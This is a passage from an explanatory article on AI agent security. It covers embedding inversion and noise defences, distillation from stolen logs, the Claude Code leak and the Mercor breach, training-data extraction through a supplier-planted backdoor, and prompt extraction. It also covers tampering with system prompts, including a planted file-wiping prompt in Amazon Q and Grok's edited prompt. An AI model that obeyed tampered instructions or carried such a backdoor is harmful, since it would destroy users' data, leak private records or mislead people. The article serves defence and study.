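- A vector translated into the other format and back should return to where it started. This is cycle consistency. If F₁ translates from the unknown model to the known one and F₂ translates back, training reduces the average of |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|².
- Pairs of vectors should stay about as similar as they were before the translation.

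A translation could satisfy cycle consistency even if it swapped texts about cats with texts about taxes, as long as it swapped them back on the return trip. The condition on distances makes this harder, because texts about cats must also stay near texts about dogs. For one pair of models, dropping either condition reduced the share of correctly matched texts from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on texts from the same question-and-answer collection as the training texts. They translated each vector and looked for its nearest neighbour among the true vectors of 8,192 texts. The nearest vector was that of the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the true ones.

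The thief can then infer facts about the text from the translated vectors, an attack called attribute inference. He embeds a list of possible topics or diseases with his own model and checks which lie closest to each vector. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time. The same test on the original vectors, using the model that produced them, scored 24% to 34%, so the translation barely reduced accuracy.

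Medical records were a harder test, because the translator had trained on general-knowledge text from Wikipedia. For each record, the thief had ten guesses from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one was right. When the two models had different underlying networks, the thief succeeded on 9% to 36% of records. With the right embedding model, the rate would have been 76% to 100%. When the two models shared the same underlying network, the thief did better using the stolen vectors without translation.

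Jha and colleagues passed the translated vectors of 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron to an inversion method, then had another language model judge whether each output revealed anything about the original email. With the best pairs of models, up to 80% of the outputs (40 of 50) did. This test is much easier to pass than exact recovery. For example, the vector of an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a garbled phrase about an employee's complaint to the public, with the company's name misspelled. A thief could use such output to pick out emails worth pursuing, but not to quote from them.

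The method also needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of models, translation worked almost as well with 50,000 vectors as with a million, matching 81% of texts correctly, but 10,000 vectors gave only 1%. The refund agent's few hundred pages of policies would make far too few chunks, though a big shop's archive of customer messages could easily supply enough. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to run it several times and keep the best result. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, avoids much of this trouble by assuming that the conversion is close to a simple rotation. It groups each set of vectors into clusters, pairs clusters that have the same pattern of similarities to the others, and fits a rotation to the pairs. It uses about 60,000 vectors and runs on an ordinary processor.

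### Inversion without training data

A thief who can query the victim's embedding model but lacks the time or data to train an attack could use *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds the text one token at a time. A small language model proposes next tokens, and the thief's own embedding model turns each candidate text into a vector. The thief sends a few of the candidates to the victim's model and uses the vectors it returns to fit a formula that converts the thief's vectors into the victim's. With this formula, the thief can estimate how close the remaining candidates are to the stolen vector without further queries. The ten best partial texts go on to the next round, and the fit improves as the victim's model returns more vectors.

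This took an average of 2,180 queries per stolen vector, but most were short, so they totaled only about 14,000 tokens. At $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, the price Morris and colleagues paid OpenAI in 2023, one vector would cost about a seventh of a cent. A database of a million vectors would cost about $1,400 but would need more than two billion queries, which an embedding provider might notice.

Zero2Text normally recovers the subject and some phrases of the original text. From the embedding of a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building equipment, it produced a differently worded description that named BACnet and linked it to building automation. Kim and colleagues report that it did far better than vec2text, but they gave vec2text only 1,000 training examples instead of millions. Their test shows that Zero2Text works better for a thief with little data, but doesn't show whether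 it would beat a fully trained vec2text.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that reconstructs text from embeddings without sending each new guess back to the embedding model. If it works well on commercial embeddings, a provider would detect little of the reconstruction by watching for long runs of similar queries.

### Adding noise to the vectors

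The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every number in an embedding before storing it. The typical size of these random numbers is called λ. Morris and colleagues measured how this noise affected search and inversion with GTR-base. They scored search from 0 to 1 and reconstruction from 0 to 100 using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the guess shares with the original.

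| Noise λ | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 looks almost ideal, since it ruined the reconstruction and reduced search quality by only 2%. Search still works because only the noise along the query's direction affects a document's score. For a query vector of length 1, that typically changes the score by about 0.01. Inversion needs the whole vector, and noise across all 768 numbers moves it by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. At a noise level of 0.1, the scores shift by about 0.1, which is enough to erase the differences between relevant and irrelevant documents.

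Those results came from an attack that ignored the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, designed one that accounts for it. They assume the thief can query the protected embedding service, so every vector he sees is noisy, including those of his own guesses. Ordinary vec2text then compares two noisy vectors, and the difference between them contains noise of length √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. When a guess is close to the right text, this noise can outweigh the real difference, and the corrector starts revising the guess to fit the noise.

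The new attack first trains a network to remove noise. This normally requires clean vectors, which the thief doesn't have. But if he knows how strong the noise is, he can use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical result, to calculate the network's average error from the noisy vectors alone. He can measure the noise's strength by sending the same text ten times and seeing how much the returned vectors vary. The attack then cleans both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess before comparing them.

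Vec2text trained on noisy vectors reached a BLEU score of 19 on GTR-base with noise of 0.01. The denoising attack reached 49 at the same noise level, and 40 when the noise was twice as strong as in training. Vec2text reached 63 with no noise. Noise weak enough to leave search intact therefore gives much less protection than one would expect from the 2023 figures. It may give even less if the operator uses a public embedding model and adds the noise afterwards, because a thief can then get clean vectors for their own texts from the provider, which makes it easier to learn how to remove the noise.

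Kim and colleagues also conclude that noise fails to stop their attack, but their figures support this only for mild noise. At the strongest calibrated setting, Zero2Text's score for single matching words fell from 35 to 20. That is close to the 16 it scored on vectors scrambled by a cruder kind of random noise, so little was left to recover. The comparison measures only inversion, not whether vectors that noisy can still be searched.

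Other designs try to get more protection from the same amount of noise. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) let the owner name what is private, such as illnesses. They then train a network to find the positions in the vector that reveal it, and add most of the noise there. They report less leakage and more useful embeddings than with uniform noise, but the owner has to decide in advance what to protect. The shop might choose names and addresses and forget that "staying with her sister" is private too.

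*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tested embeddings that merge the tokens of a text in blocks of four and then add noise. Up to ten rounds of a general-purpose inversion attack recovered no meaningful wording. This is the best result for a defence among these tests. But plain noise also looked safe until somebody built an attack for it, and nobody has yet tested an attack designed for blocks of four tokens.

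### Hiding the document behind invented questions

The operator can also leave a document's embedding out of the database instead of altering it. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have a language model write several questions that each document could answer. The database stores only the questions' embeddings, and a separate list links each question to its document. For the refund policy, one question might be "Can I return a kettle that arrived cracked?" The embedding of Maya's message is close to that question's embedding, so the agent still finds the policy, but a thief who inverts the stored embedding recovers only the question.

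The defence had little effect on how well search worked. The recovered text averaged 0.27 on a 0-to-1 score for words shared with the original document, or 0.34 when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. These figures overstate how much private content the attack recovered, because even unrelated English texts share words such as "the" and "of". The defence was a modest improvement on earlier ones, reducing the number of words recovered by about 12%.

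This approach suits a manual better than an agent's notes on its customers. A useful question about a policy doesn't have to reveal the policy's terms, but one about Maya's note might be "Which customer is staying with her sister?", which reveals the secret.

It also does not hide what users ask, because a dishonest database host could still copy the embedding of every message Maya sends. Users' questions are usually short, and short texts are the easiest to invert. Vec2text exactly recovered 66% of a set of Quora questions that averaged 16 tokens.

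### Encryption and its cost to search

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also has the key. It gives less protection against someone who breaks into a running database, because the database has to decrypt the vectors to compare them.

An alternative that takes little computation is to disguise the vectors in a way that preserves their similarities, so that the database can search them without a key. Feng and colleagues point out that one such proposal, multiplying every vector by a secret number, gives no protection. If the secret number is 5, the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. The thief divides by that length to get the original back. A secret rotation would be harder to undo, but it preserves the pattern of distances that vec2vec exploits. A thief with enough vectors might therefore recover the rotation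 with Dar's method.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this weakness because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh proposed using it to compare text embeddings in 2022. The database could then score documents without decrypting any vectors, and only the holder of the key could read the scores.

But encrypted search is slow, partly because each encrypted multiplication takes far longer than an ordinary one. The database also has to do more of them. A normal vector database skips most documents by identifying which groups of vectors are far from the query, but one that can't read the vectors or the scores generally has to score every document. For a million documents with 1,536 numbers each, that is about 1.5 billion multiplications per query. Software can pack many numbers into one encrypted operation, which reduces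 the delay but doesn't remove it. The shop might accept this for a few thousand sensitive notes, but probably not for its whole archive.

### When the plain text is stored beside the vector

Recovering text from embeddings matters less if the thief can read the original documents. An agent needs the text of any document it retrieves, because the language model can't use the embedding in its place. Many systems, including OpenClaw's search index, keep the text and the embedding in the same record. Defences that protect only the embeddings are largely ineffective for these systems.

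A thief may need inversion to read the documents when different organisations hold the text and the vectors. Morris and colleagues describe hosted databases to which a company sends only embeddings. The host returns the ID number of the best match, and the company looks up the text on its own computers. A thief who broke into the host would find no text, so inversion would be the only way to read the documents. Elaasar and Lopes point to organisations that delete the text and keep only the vectors in order to hold less personal data. The text may still be recoverable from those vectors. Vectors can also remain by accident after the text is deleted, for example when a search index keeps a deleted entry.

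No one knows how many databases fall into each group. All the attacks described here were demonstrations by researchers on test collections. A thief today would probably look for plain text first and try inversion only if he found none. But the operator can't assume the vectors are unreadable. If only three employees may read the refund agent's notes on its customers, the same limit should apply to the embeddings of those notes.

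## Can an agent be copied or reverse engineered from its stored data?

A thief can often use an agent's stored data to build something that behaves much like it. For example, a rival shop that had the refund agent's system prompt, tool list and policies could rent the same language model and have a similar agent running within days. An agent built on a specially trained model is much harder to copy, because the results of the training are in the model's weights, which are not included in prompts, program code, training examples or logs.

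Reverse engineering here means working out how an agent is built or reproducing its behaviour. A thief who has the source code can see how the agent calls its tools but can't predict what the model will decide. A large set of logs may let a thief imitate the agent's decisions without knowing the rules behind them.

### What each kind of data gives away

The tool definitions in the table describe to the model what each tool does and what information it needs. A grading rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, which developers use when they train or test a model.

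| Stolen data | What a thief learns | What he still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | The agent's rules, the order of its checks and the actions open to it | The surrounding program and the model |
| Program code | How the agent assembles its context, runs tools and handles errors | The model |
| Training examples | Which tasks the owner chose to teach, and the approved answers | A model to train and the computing power to train it |
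| Grading rubrics | What the owner counts as a good answer | Answers to grade, and the model |
| Logged inputs and outputs | What the agent did with real requests | Rules that seldom applied, and the model |
| Fine-tuned weights | The trained model itself | The prompts, tools and program around it |

Many operators have no weights to lose. A shop that fine-tunes a commercial model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own examples, normally does so on the provider's computers and receives only a name by which to call the result. A shop that fine-tunes a freely downloadable model does hold the weights, often as a small file called an adapter. In the most common method, the adapter stores two narrow tables of numbers, B and A, whose product is added to a large table W in the original model:

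W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A thief who copies the adapter can download the original model and add the adapter to it, so the small file is as useful to him as the full set of weights.

### The release of Claude Code's source

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the program code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Software companies usually compress a program before they release it, which makes the code hard to read. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).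 The Hacker News counted nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic quickly withdrew the release, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had already made more than 40,000 copies.

The leaked files included Claude Code's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic it uses to carry out tasks, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) also lists system prompts and switches for unreleased features. Competitors could therefore see some of Anthropic's plans as well as its existing work.

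VentureBeat called Claude Code's source code "a literal blueprint" for building a commercially viable agent. That description fits the program, but the program sends each context to a model on Anthropic's servers. Anyone running a copy has to pay for that model or connect a different one, which will make different decisions with the same tools.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the code exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The statement does not mention model weights, but VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Code source code was exposed through an npm packaging mistake* says they stayed private. This is easy to believe, since the program does not need to include the weights and thousands of people had copies they could search for them.

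### The Mercor breach

A break-in at the data supplier Mercor, also in March 2026, may have exposed how AI companies train their models, which the Claude Code release did not reveal. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. One supplier can therefore hold confidential material from several competing AI companies.

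The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that passes requests to many model providers. On 24 March, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. They were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious versions searched each computer that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attacker. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker stole its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner it used on its own software. Customers using LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected because that package specifies the exact version of each component instead of fetching the newest.

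Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected contractors in June, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed the theft and published samples. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

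Most of the detailed claims about training methods come from the samples. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis, used two small files that Lapsus$ released. The table compares such claims with what Mercor (2026) said when it announced the end of its investigation.

| Subject | Mercor's account | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The malicious LiteLLM release | The anonymous analysis suspects an additional or earlier break-in |
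| Amount taken | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no total | Lapsus$ claims up to four terabytes |
| Contractors' personal data | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected | A lawsuit alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed |
| AI companies' data | The impact on customer information was "very limited" | The anonymous analysis describes tasks, rubrics and model outputs from several companies |
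| Ransom | Mercor does not mention one | Lapsus$ told the anonymous analyst that Mercor paid |

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people are 0.8% of five million, which a company might well call a very limited subset. The malicious software was available to download for 40 minutes, but Mercor says the intruder had access for days. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* argues that 40 minutes was too short for thieves to establish access and remove four terabytes. Copying that much in six days takes about 7.7 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection can handle. The analysis may be right that there was a second way in, but the size of the theft is poor evidence for it.

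The claims about training methods are harder to judge. The sample files typically contained one or two rows from each table, so even if they are genuine, they show what kinds of material Mercor stored but not how much the thieves took. Mercor says harm to customers was limited because many of them run their projects on their own platforms. That is plausible, but Mercor gave its findings to each customer privately, so outsiders cannot check them. Soon after the theft, Kannegieter also wrote that it was unclear how much training data or process information had leaked.

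If a rival got the rubrics, it would learn which tasks a laboratory considered worth paying experts for and how the laboratory marked the answers. It could train a model on the approved answers, or use them to get misleadingly high scores on tests that contain the same questions. It would learn less about why the laboratory chose those criteria, since a copy made on one day may omit earlier versions that failed.

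Meta responded by suspending its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI investigated whether the theft had exposed its training data but continued its current projects, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported, while Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. But the headline on Dina's July article, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), said that Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta had quietly resumed work with it.

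Contractors began suing on 1 April. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in Northern California that month, and a press report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre put the total at seven or more. The suits are mainly about personal data, such as recorded interviews and images of contractors' faces, so they may never establish what the thieves learned about training. The court papers may not add evidence on the size of the theft either, since the complaint described in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* takes its figures from public reporting, which relied heavily on the attackers.

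Whether any rival bought the data or trained a model on them is not publicly known.

### Training a new model on stolen logs

A thief without the weights can try to imitate a model by distillation, which means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For an agent, the student has to learn sequences of actions as well as single answers. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents one such sequence as

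τ = (s, u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T))

Here, s is the system prompt, u is the task, each a is an action by the agent, and each o is what the agent observed after that action. The shop's log of Maya's complaint already has this form. Her message is u, the agent's search for the refund policy is a₀, the policy it found is o₀, and its request for a photograph is a₁.

Training then makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's actions. For each token of an action, the usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. If training raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.11. The student has to predict only what the agent did next, not the customer's messages or the tool results.

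A model can gain a lot from a fairly small number of another model's answers. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. On 30 problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, Qwen's score rose from 8 to 15, compared with Gemini's 18. But the team had picked those 1,000 examples from 59,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality. A random 1,000 raised the score only to 11, and all 59,000 raised it to 16. Stolen logs would be more like the random set, unless the thief could pick out the best conversations. Qwen had also learned a good deal of mathematics in its original training, so the examples may have mainly taught it to use what it already knew.

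Training an agent generally requires examples of many different situations. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a teacher model that attempted 3,000 tasks on six practice websites. Researchers kept only the successful attempts, which in one version produced 16,353 training examples of a single step each. The refund agent could record that many steps in a little over three weeks at 1,000 five-step conversations a week.

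The total overstates the variety, however. Clicking and filling in forms made up 89% of the steps, and going back to the previous page only 0.3%, or about 49 examples. A thief's copy of the refund agent would similarly learn from thousands of ordinary refunds, but perhaps only a handful of the suspicious cases in which the agent's caution matters most.

Stolen logs may also lack the teacher's reasoning. Every response in the web-agent training set included written reasoning before the action, but commercial providers often hide their models' reasoning or return only a summary. Logs contain mistakes too, which a student model will copy unless someone removes them. A thief who also stole a rubric could have another model apply it to the logs and discard the bad conversations.

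Distillation can transfer habits as well as skills. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares how 18 models from eight providers use tools, looking only at choices that the task leaves open, such as whether to make a redundant check. In a controlled experiment, distillation made the student model's tool-use habits more like its teacher's and less like those of an unrelated model. By simpler measures, the student became more similar to both models, so those measures couldn't distinguish copying from general improvement. A company that suspects a rival of training on its stolen logs might look for shared habits, though agents can also share habits because they learned from the same public material.

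A customer can collect the data needed to distil a model that is open to the public by sending it questions and saving the answers, without stealing any logs. Kannegieter notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Stolen logs are more useful when the agent is private, or when the thief wants to know what real customers ask.

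### Recovering private records from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned weights can also reveal some of the records used to train them, because a model may memorise exact passages. A thief who has the weights can calculate how probable the model finds any text he chooses. Suppose the shop fine-tuned a model on emails, one of which contained a customer's four-digit door code. The thief can put all 10,000 possible codes into the same sentence and rank them by probability. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2019, called exposure:

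exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and the thief has found it. If it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 bit, about what to expect from a model that had never seen the code. The thief needs to know the rough wording of the sentence. The method works better on records that appeared many times in training.

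In 2025 Zhexin Zhang and colleagues showed that the supplier of an open model can prepare it to reveal data that customers later train it on. They first trained a model, as a supplier could before release, to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger was an instruction to repeat a training query that began with a given word. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 new examples, as an unsuspecting customer might. The backdoor still worked, and the model repeated queries from the new examples.

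The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word under practical conditions, and up to 94.9% under more favourable ones. The attacker only had to send requests to the fine-tuned model and did not need to copy its weights. If the shop had trained such a model on its customer messages, the supplier might have been able to read most of them by writing to the refund agent.

These figures are for an attack in which a malicious supplier put a backdoor in the model, so they don't measure what an ordinary thief could recover from a model without one. The experiment also used public datasets in place of private records. Still, it shows that training data may be recoverable from a fine-tuned model even after the training file is deleted. A shop can reduce the risk by removing names, addresses and codes from the data before fine-tuning, so that the model can't memorise them.

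### Should operators rely on keeping prompts secret?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One reason is that an agent may disclose its prompt if asked in the right way. Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito found in 2023 that simple requests could extract hidden prompts from many language models with high probability. Another reason is that prompts leak by accident, as Claude Code's did. Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude chat apps since 2024, so it evidently doesn't rely on their secrecy to keep those apps safe.

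The argument for keeping an agent's rules secret is that an attacker who has read them can plan around them. If he knows that the refund agent passes claims above £100 to a member of staff, he can claim £99. But he could also find the limit by experiment. If the limit is below £1,000 and he can tell from each claim whether he was above or below it, he can halve the range each time, and would need only about ten claims to find a secret limit to the nearest pound.

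Ten claims may be enough to expose him if somebody is monitoring the claims. Secrecy also helps more with rules that are hard to discover by trial and error, such as a check for several accounts sharing a delivery address. Banks keep some fraud checks confidential for this reason. A prompt that took months to write may also be worth hiding from competitors, even if it contains nothing dangerous.

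These are good reasons not to publish a prompt, but the shop can't rely on secrecy as a defence. Secrecy delays an attacker by an unknown amount, and the shop may not learn when an attacker has obtained the prompt. The shop should assume that a determined attacker has read it, keep passwords out of it, and enforce the refund limit in the payment tool. The shop also needs to control who can edit the prompt, which matters more than who can read it. The prompts exposed at the consulting firm McKinsey were more dangerous because an intruder could have rewritten them.

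## What happens when someone rewrites an agent's instructions and settings?

An agent follows rewritten instructions from its next request, because the program reloads the system prompt each time. Many operators keep prompts and settings in a database so that they can change them quickly. A change to program code normally has to pass a second programmer's review, automated tests and a release, but a manager who wants the refund agent to stop offering vouchers can edit one row on a settings page and see the result within a minute. An intruder who can write to that row can change the agent just as quickly and avoid the same checks. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, lists this method as *Modify AI Agent Configuration* and points out that such a change persists beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration.

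### One changed figure in the refund agent

Suppose someone adds a zero to one line of the refund agent's system prompt:

> Before: Pass any refund above £100 to a member of staff.
>
> After: Pass any refund above £1,000 to a member of staff.

A customer then writes that a £640 stand mixer arrived broken and attaches a photograph. Under the old line, the model passes the claim to a member of staff, who may notice that the photograph shows a different mixer. Under the new line, the model requests a full refund, the program attaches the shop's credential, and the payment service pays. The payment records show a valid key and a real order, and the agent's log shows that it followed its rule. If the payment tool has its own £100 limit, it refuses the request despite the edit.

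An edited prompt works only when the model follows it. Edits to other settings can be more reliable because ordinary program code applies them every time.

| Setting | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Refund, look up order, pass to staff | Refund, look up order | The agent can't pass on a doubtful claim |
| Routing rule, which chooses the model for each request | Damage claims go to the most capable model | Damage claims go to the cheapest model | The agent misjudges more photographs |
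| Retrieval filter, which limits what a search may return | Current policies only | All policies | A withdrawn, more generous policy can enter the context |
| Permission | Refunds go only to the original card | Refunds go to any account | A false claimant can have the money sent elsewhere |

Some configuration files can also start programs. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software behind Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically.

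### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey's consultants use Lilli, an internal AI platform the firm launched in 2023, to search its research, analyse documents and prepare client work. They send it more than 500,000 requests a month. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the security start-up CodeWall found a way into Lilli's database without a password.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent began with technical documentation that McKinsey had left public. It listed more than 200 endpoints, which are web addresses where a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them didn't check who sent a request, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

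That endpoint received data as pairs of field names and values. In the pair "search_text: cracked kettle", for example, "search_text" is the field name and "cracked kettle" is the value. Lilli's software handled the values with parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, but it pasted the field names straight into the database command. A visitor could therefore change the command by sending a specially written field name. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries don't protect table and column names the way they protect values. To prevent this, programmers normally accept only names on a fixed list.

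The database's error messages repeated the field names, so CodeWall's agent could tell that the names had reached the command. Each failed attempt revealed a little more about the command's structure, and after fifteen rounds the database began returning real records. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and $20 worth of model use. A widely used scanning tool and McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw.

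CodeWall reports that it could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document chunks from the knowledge base that Lilli searches. It also found 95 configurations covering 12 types of model, including system prompts and safety rules. Its most serious claim is that the same flaw would also have allowed an attacker to change the data. CodeWall says Lilli's system prompts were in the database, so an attacker could have replaced them with a single command. The attacker might have instructed Lilli to distort financial advice, or to put confidential details into answers that consultants would paste into emails to clients. At 500,000 requests a month, a prompt shared by the whole platform would apply to more than 16,000 requests a day.

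CodeWall does not report rewriting any prompt. It says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm each weakness, and it describes no test that changed a row. It published none of the commands it used. The security analyst Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds the flaw credible but notes the lack of screenshots or any evidence of the compromised account's permissions. Those permissions matter for the claim about prompts, because a database can let an account save searches without letting it edit the table of prompts. CodeWall also lists the 95 configurations among its finds "beyond the database", but says elsewhere that the prompts were in the database. A security director quoted by The Stack referred to "95 writable system prompts", which is more than CodeWall's own account establishes.

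The figures for data have a similar problem. Kiledjian distinguishes what an intruder could have reached, what they opened and what they took, and thinks CodeWall blurs the three. The 46.5 million could be a count of rows rather than messages anyone read. CodeWall also listed 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and "never at risk". If so, CodeWall had only the file names, which can still be sensitive.

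McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey gave no figures and did not mention prompts or employees' own messages, so its statement and much of CodeWall's account can both be true.

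CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an invitation to prospective customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was CodeWall's only employee. But he also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the worst errors, but this doesn't mean it endorsed the numbers.

### The edit to Grok's prompt

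At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users who mention it on the social network X. After the change, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, Newsday (2025) reported.

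Users noticed almost at once. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck asked Grok about a photograph from a dog show and got an answer about the same subject. She suspected a deliberate instruction because Grok's answers kept making nearly identical points, and a chatbot's answers normally vary. She also thought that whoever wrote the instruction had mistakenly made it take effect far more often than intended. An instruction that took effect only when people asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

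The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and someone deleted many of them. xAI took nearly two days to explain. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or publish the altered wording. Grok gave one user a supposed copy, but a chatbot can invent such a text.

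Three months earlier, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users caught the edit because xAI let them read the prompt, Fortune (2025) reported. The company removed the instruction after they complained. Letting users see the prompt can therefore help them catch a narrow edit that few would notice from the answers alone.

### The malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

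In July 2025, an outsider attacked Amazon's Q Developer through its program code instead of a database. Q Developer can read and change a programmer's files, and many people use it through an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The outsider added code to the extension that would start the assistant with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

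AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with overly broad permissions. Amazon's automated build system, which turns source code into a finished release, used the token to access the extension's public code repository. In a separate notice, AWS (2025) explained that an outsider could steal such a token by proposing a code change that the build system runs automatically. The proposed code would copy the token from the computer's memory, and the attacker could then use it to write to the repository directly.

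Amazon then shipped the malicious code to users in version 1.84.0. The code failed to run because of a syntax error, and AWS says it changed no customer's systems. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to date the insertion to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the removal to 18 July. The replacement came out early on 19 July, about 31 hours after the bad version. The attacker set the malicious step to run only when Amazon built the public release, so it did not run during the tests. Prompts stored with program code normally go through review, but the attacker had a token that let him avoid it.

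### Who could make the change, and who noticed

The table also includes an authorised edit that Anthropic made to Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic knew what it had changed but still took days to connect the edit with its effect.

| System | Who could write | How people noticed | How long it lasted | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | By CodeWall's account, anyone who found the flaw | CodeWall told McKinsey | McKinsey closed the endpoints two days after CodeWall found them; the flaw's full age is unknown | None reported |
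| Grok, May 2025 | Someone able to bypass xAI's review, apparently an employee | Users saw irrelevant answers | Several hours | Political claims in unrelated conversations |
| Q Developer | An outsider with a stolen token | Researchers told Amazon | Five days in the code, about 31 hours as the newest release | None, because of a syntax error |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's own staff | Users complained, and Anthropic ran wider tests | Four days | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

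Grok's edit was short-lived because its effect was absurd and public. Tampering with Lilli would have been harder for its users to notice, since a slightly worse financial estimate looks like an ordinary mistake and each consultant sees only their own answers.

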